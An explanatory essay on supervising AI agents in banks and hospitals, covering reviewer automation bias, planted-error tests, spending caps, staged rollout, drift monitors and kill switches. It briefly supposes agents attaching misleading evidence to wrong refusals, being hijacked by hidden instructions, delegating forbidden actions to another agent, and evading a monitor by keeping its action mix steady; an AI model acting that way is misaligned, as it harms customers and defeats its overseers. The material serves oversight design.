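*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes doctors change their minds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

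The doctors also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where the sources didn't seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already found the AI convincing may have judged its sources more kindly. Still, the pattern suggests that attaching evidence to a wrong answer can make a reviewer less likely to reject it. If the refund agent refuses a claim and attaches a signed receipt for a different parcel, the reviewer may approve the refusal because of the receipt.

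The bank could also show the reviewer a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors trained in using AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which had planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The three models came from different families, which should make shared mistakes less common.

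Bank staff have been studied less, and the best evidence concerns a predictive model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, some from a model that used both, and the rest had no advice. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and that relying on the second kind could lead them to discriminate.

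The warning made little difference. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. Random choices between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so participants weren't following it blindly, but they followed the biased model as often as the fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't reliably prevent discrimination.

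### What approval costs, and how to test it

At two minutes each, 1,000 decisions a day take 33 staff hours, or more than four people working full time. Two minutes may be too little for a reviewer who has to open the merchant's reply. In one simulation cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, the bank would need 75 staff hours a day.

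Studies give mixed results on whether AI-drafted messages to patients save time. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which reviewing the drafts might offset. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, which found that correcting AI mistakes can take up doctors' time.

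A bank that hurries its reviewers to save money will probably get worse reviews. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an online experiment with pathology experts, reliance on AI suggestions increased under time pressure. Some reviewers may hardly change anything. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. Those notes may have been fine, so a bank can't tell whether its reviewers are careful from an approval log full of unchanged decisions.

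The bank could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing 100 wrong decisions into their ordinary queue, with software that stops those decisions from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they catch 80, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 71% to 87%. The bank should also count the correct decisions they reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 100 errors.

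Planted errors need to be about as rare as real ones. In the experiments with doctors' messages and diagnoses, 22% to 50% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. But at a 2% error rate, a bank employee who reviews 240 decisions in an eight-hour shift would see about five wrong ones, and may stop looking for them. At that rate, the 100 planted errors would have to be spread over 5,000 decisions, which would take one employee about 21 shifts to review. Few banks run anything like this test, since only one in five in Risk.net's survey formally monitors whether human review works.

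Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to check an agent's work. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) argue that a credit analyst who hasn't made decisions for years can't properly review an agent that makes them. All three work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank. They propose measuring staff competence before automation, measuring it again on realistic cases, and requiring a minimum amount of practice.

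The bank could save time by requiring approval only for the riskiest decisions. Reviewing 100 a day instead of 1,000 would take just over three hours. The bank would then depend on its rule for choosing those 100, so it should plant errors among the other 900 as well.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

Permissions don't make the agent more accurate. They limit what its mistakes can do. If software outside the agent blocks any refund above $500 and any refund after the 200th of the day, the direct loss can't exceed:

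200 × $500 = $100,000 a day

This holds whether the agent is wrong 1% of the time, is always wrong, or has been taken over by a fraudster through hidden instructions. The total loss depends on how quickly someone notices. If nobody does for ten days, the bank could lose $1 million.

Limiting the total amount refunded may work better than limiting the number of refunds. Suppose the agent normally pays out $12,000 a day. A daily limit of $20,000 would rarely interfere with its work and would cut the most it could pay out in a day by 80%.

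The cap limits only the money the agent pays out. It doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, and those refusals may also break the law on card disputes. Nor does it limit the harm if the agent discloses someone's account data. On a day when the agent reaches the cap, honest customers have to wait for their money.

Limits can fail in ordinary ways, most of which a tester can check directly:

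- request a refund of $500.01, and another in a foreign currency
- send two requests at the same moment when the agent has made 199 refunds, to see if both go through
- try to pay through every other system the agent can reach
- ask a second agent to do what the first one may not

The last test addresses a problem that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe, in which individually valid permissions combine into an action nobody authorised. For example, the refund agent can't change a customer's details, but it might be able to ask an address-change agent to do so. That restriction would then work only if the second agent checked who had made the request.

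### Why clinical harm has no simple cap

Limiting a hospital's referral agent to 100 bookings a day wouldn't limit the harm the way a dollar cap does, because a patient may die from a single missed cancer referral. The agent can also cause harm by failing to act, and no limit on its actions can prevent that.

| Action | Can someone reverse it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong person | Often | The cost of recovering it |
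| Wrongly refused refund | Yes | Weeks without the money |
| Account data sent to a stranger | No | The stranger has the data |
| Badly chosen appointment | Usually | Inconvenience |
| Urgent referral booked as routine | Only the booking | The time the patient lost |
| Wrong drug given to a patient | No | Any injury it caused |

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) proposes that clinical agents should work only within predefined safety boundaries. Its examples of suitable actions in kidney care include coordinating referrals, sorting messages and passing cases to clinicians. The article is a roadmap, not a trial. Its examples also differ a lot in risk. An agent that sorts an urgent message as routine can delay care, just as the referral agent can.

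A hospital can still make some harm less likely by giving the agent more freedom to take safer actions than riskier ones. It could let the agent mark a referral as urgent but not remove a doctor's urgent mark. It could also require a nurse to read any referral before the agent books it more than two weeks ahead. This would limit how long a missed urgent case could go unread, though two weeks could still be too long for some patients. A clinic with no open slot for eleven weeks would also send nearly every referral to the nurse.

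### Releasing the agent gradually

Gradual release limits how many people a fault affects before the institution finds it. Suppose a bank's agent handles 5% of its 2,000 weekly disputes for four weeks, then 20% for another four, before it handles all of them, and that it has a fault affecting 1 dispute in 1,000. The first step covers 400 disputes, with a 33% chance that the fault appears at least once. The second covers 1,600, with an 80% chance. If the bank released the agent to everyone at once, it would expect eight failures in the first four weeks, compared with 0.4 at the 5% step. Gradual release therefore reduces early damage, but it may not reveal the fault until most customers are exposed to it.

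Expanding an agent's use in steps works badly when harm takes time to appear. If the referral agent wrongly gives an urgent patient a routine appointment eleven weeks away, a hospital that expands the agent's use after four weeks will do so before the patient has seen a doctor. The hospital needs a nurse to check a sample of routine bookings during each step instead of waiting for complaints.

The institution should also practise reducing the agent's authority. If the bank can't cut the agent's share of disputes from 20% back to 5% within an hour, each expansion is close to permanent. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that an agent never gain authority automatically, however good its record. They propose that a person approve each increase, that the approval expire after a set time, and that violations can reduce the agent's authority immediately.

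### Monitoring for slow failures

Monitoring finds problems only after they have begun, and it works best for sudden changes. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, warn about "silent failure", in which a tool gradually becomes less useful while still appearing to work normally. Hospitals' incident reports are poorly suited to catching this because there may be no single incident to report. The paper calls for minimum standards for detecting such changes, with results broken down by patient group and responses agreed in advance.

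Staff can track the mix of an agent's actions as well as its violations. If the refund agent normally hands over 15% of disputes and that share falls to 5%, something has changed, even if no one has found a wrong refund yet.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated this kind of monitor with eight types of action, one of them prohibited. The simulated system first changed its mix of permitted actions and later took more prohibited ones. A monitor that compared the mix with the expected one warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted prohibited actions. The researchers built the drift to happen in that order, so the result shows only that such a monitor can help when there is an early sign. The monitor would miss an agent that refunded the wrong customers and refused the right ones in equal numbers, because the mix of actions would stay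 the same.

A bank can test its monitoring by feeding it altered records, such as a day with all the handovers removed, and timing how long a person takes to respond. If an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., the agent can keep acting for another seven hours.

### Can the bank stop it?

American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026. Respondents chose the area of AI risk in which their bank was least prepared. The headline overstates the result by adding the 34% who chose kill-switch protocols to the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators and treating the total as banks that lack these things. A respondent could choose kill switches even if the bank had a working one, or choose reporting even if the bank had no switch. The survey shows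 that many bankers worry about these two areas, but it can't show how many banks are unable to stop an agent.

A bank's AI agent could act faster than people can respond. American Banker cites Knight Capital, a US trading firm that lost $440 million within 45 minutes in August 2012 after accidentally reactivating an old program. That program wasn't AI, but Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC who now runs a technology consultancy, told American Banker that an agent could take a thousand bad actions in 20 seconds before anyone noticed. Nobody could switch it off that quickly, but an automatic limit could stop it. The refund agent's limit, for example, would block everything after the 200th refund.

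Because stopping an agent partway through its work can also do harm, Meghji recommends several stages instead of one red button. For the refund agent, they could be:

1. Reduce the daily limit from 200 refunds to 20.
2. Restrict the agent to simple cases, such as double charges.
3. Let it draft refunds but require an employee to send them.
4. Stop it completely and give every dispute to staff.

The last stage needs enough staff to handle disputes without the agent. If each dispute takes a person 15 minutes, 2,000 disputes a week take 500 hours, which is full-time work for 12 or 13 people. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs may be unable to switch the agent off without leaving disputes unresolved.

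Sumeet Chabria, another consultant and a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that a switch nobody has tested in live use "isn't a control". He wants banks to rehearse a shutdown, including who may stop the agent, what triggers the decision, what replaces the agent and who tells customers and regulators. Both men sell advice to companies that use such technology, but a rehearsal is easy to justify. The bank could stop the agent on an ordinary workday and measure how long it takes to stop acting, how many cases it leaves half-finished, and how many of those staff can complete without paying anyone twice. It could also try to reverse a batch of test refunds, because a payment that seems reversible may take weeks to recover.

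### The case for supervised autonomy

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats a dangerous rhythm without waiting for a doctor's approval, if necessary with an electric shock. Modi (2026), in *Beyond Terminator Narratives*, argues that hospitals could supervise AI agents in a similar way. He writes that doctors accepted defibrillators, even though they sometimes misread a rhythm, because the devices work within strict limits. A doctor programs which rhythms trigger treatment, the device has different levels of treatment, and clinicians can override it and later check its record of what it did.

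The referral agent could have close equivalents: written criteria for urgency, separate permissions for making and changing bookings, a nurse who can overrule it, and a complete log. The opinion piece describes well what supervision should include, but it is one cardiologist's view and contains no data on agents.

The comparison also has limits. A defibrillator reads a narrow set of signals and chooses from a short list of treatments, so engineers can test it on a large share of the heart rhythms it will encounter. The referral agent reads free text from hundreds of doctors, so its inputs are harder to cover with tests. A defibrillator has to act alone because the patient could die before anyone arrived, whereas most referrals can wait an hour for a nurse. Modi himself notes that large randomised trials have traditionally supported new treatments, while many clinical AI systems are used without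 them.

### Agents that each pass their own checks

Supervising each agent separately can miss harm that several produce together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation of 200 components that decide on credit applications. The applicants belong to two groups that are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, which makes its members harder to assess. Each component subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

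score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty

For example, two applicants might both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5. With the simulation's average starting caution of 0.3, the one with a long history (uncertainty 0.30) scores 0.41, and the one with a short history (uncertainty 0.65) scores about 0.31. If the threshold were 0.35, only the first would get credit.

Each component is tested for whether it treats applicants with the same score alike, and every component always passes. But they all become more cautious in response to the same signal about the bank's losses, which hurts applicants with short histories most. The gap between their approval rate and the other group's grew from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 steps. With an added control that monitored the overall gap and reduced the authority of the components responsible, the gap stayed at 5.2 points.

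The simulation proves that a system can pass every local check and still produce an unfair result, but it doesn't show how often this happens in banks. The components were simple decision rules, not language models, and the control measured the gap perfectly and responded without delay. A single component with the same penalty would also disadvantage people with short histories, so much of the effect comes from the scoring rule and the shared signal rather than from agents influencing each other. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits.

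A bank that already compares approval rates across its whole loan book would probably notice a 41-point gap. People reviewing loans one at a time probably wouldn't, because each refusal would have a consistent reason. The experiment with banking professionals also suggests that reviewers often go along with biased advice even when warned. The objection is therefore a reason to supervise outcomes across all the agents rather than to reject supervised autonomy.

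The same could happen with a hospital's appointments. Suppose the referral agent offers slots at short notice, a reminder agent asks patients to confirm by text within a day, and a third agent gives unconfirmed slots to other patients. Each agent follows its own rules, but patients without a mobile phone keep losing their appointments. This wouldn't appear in any agent's error reports, so to notice it, the hospital would have to compare how long different groups of patients wait between first referral and visit.
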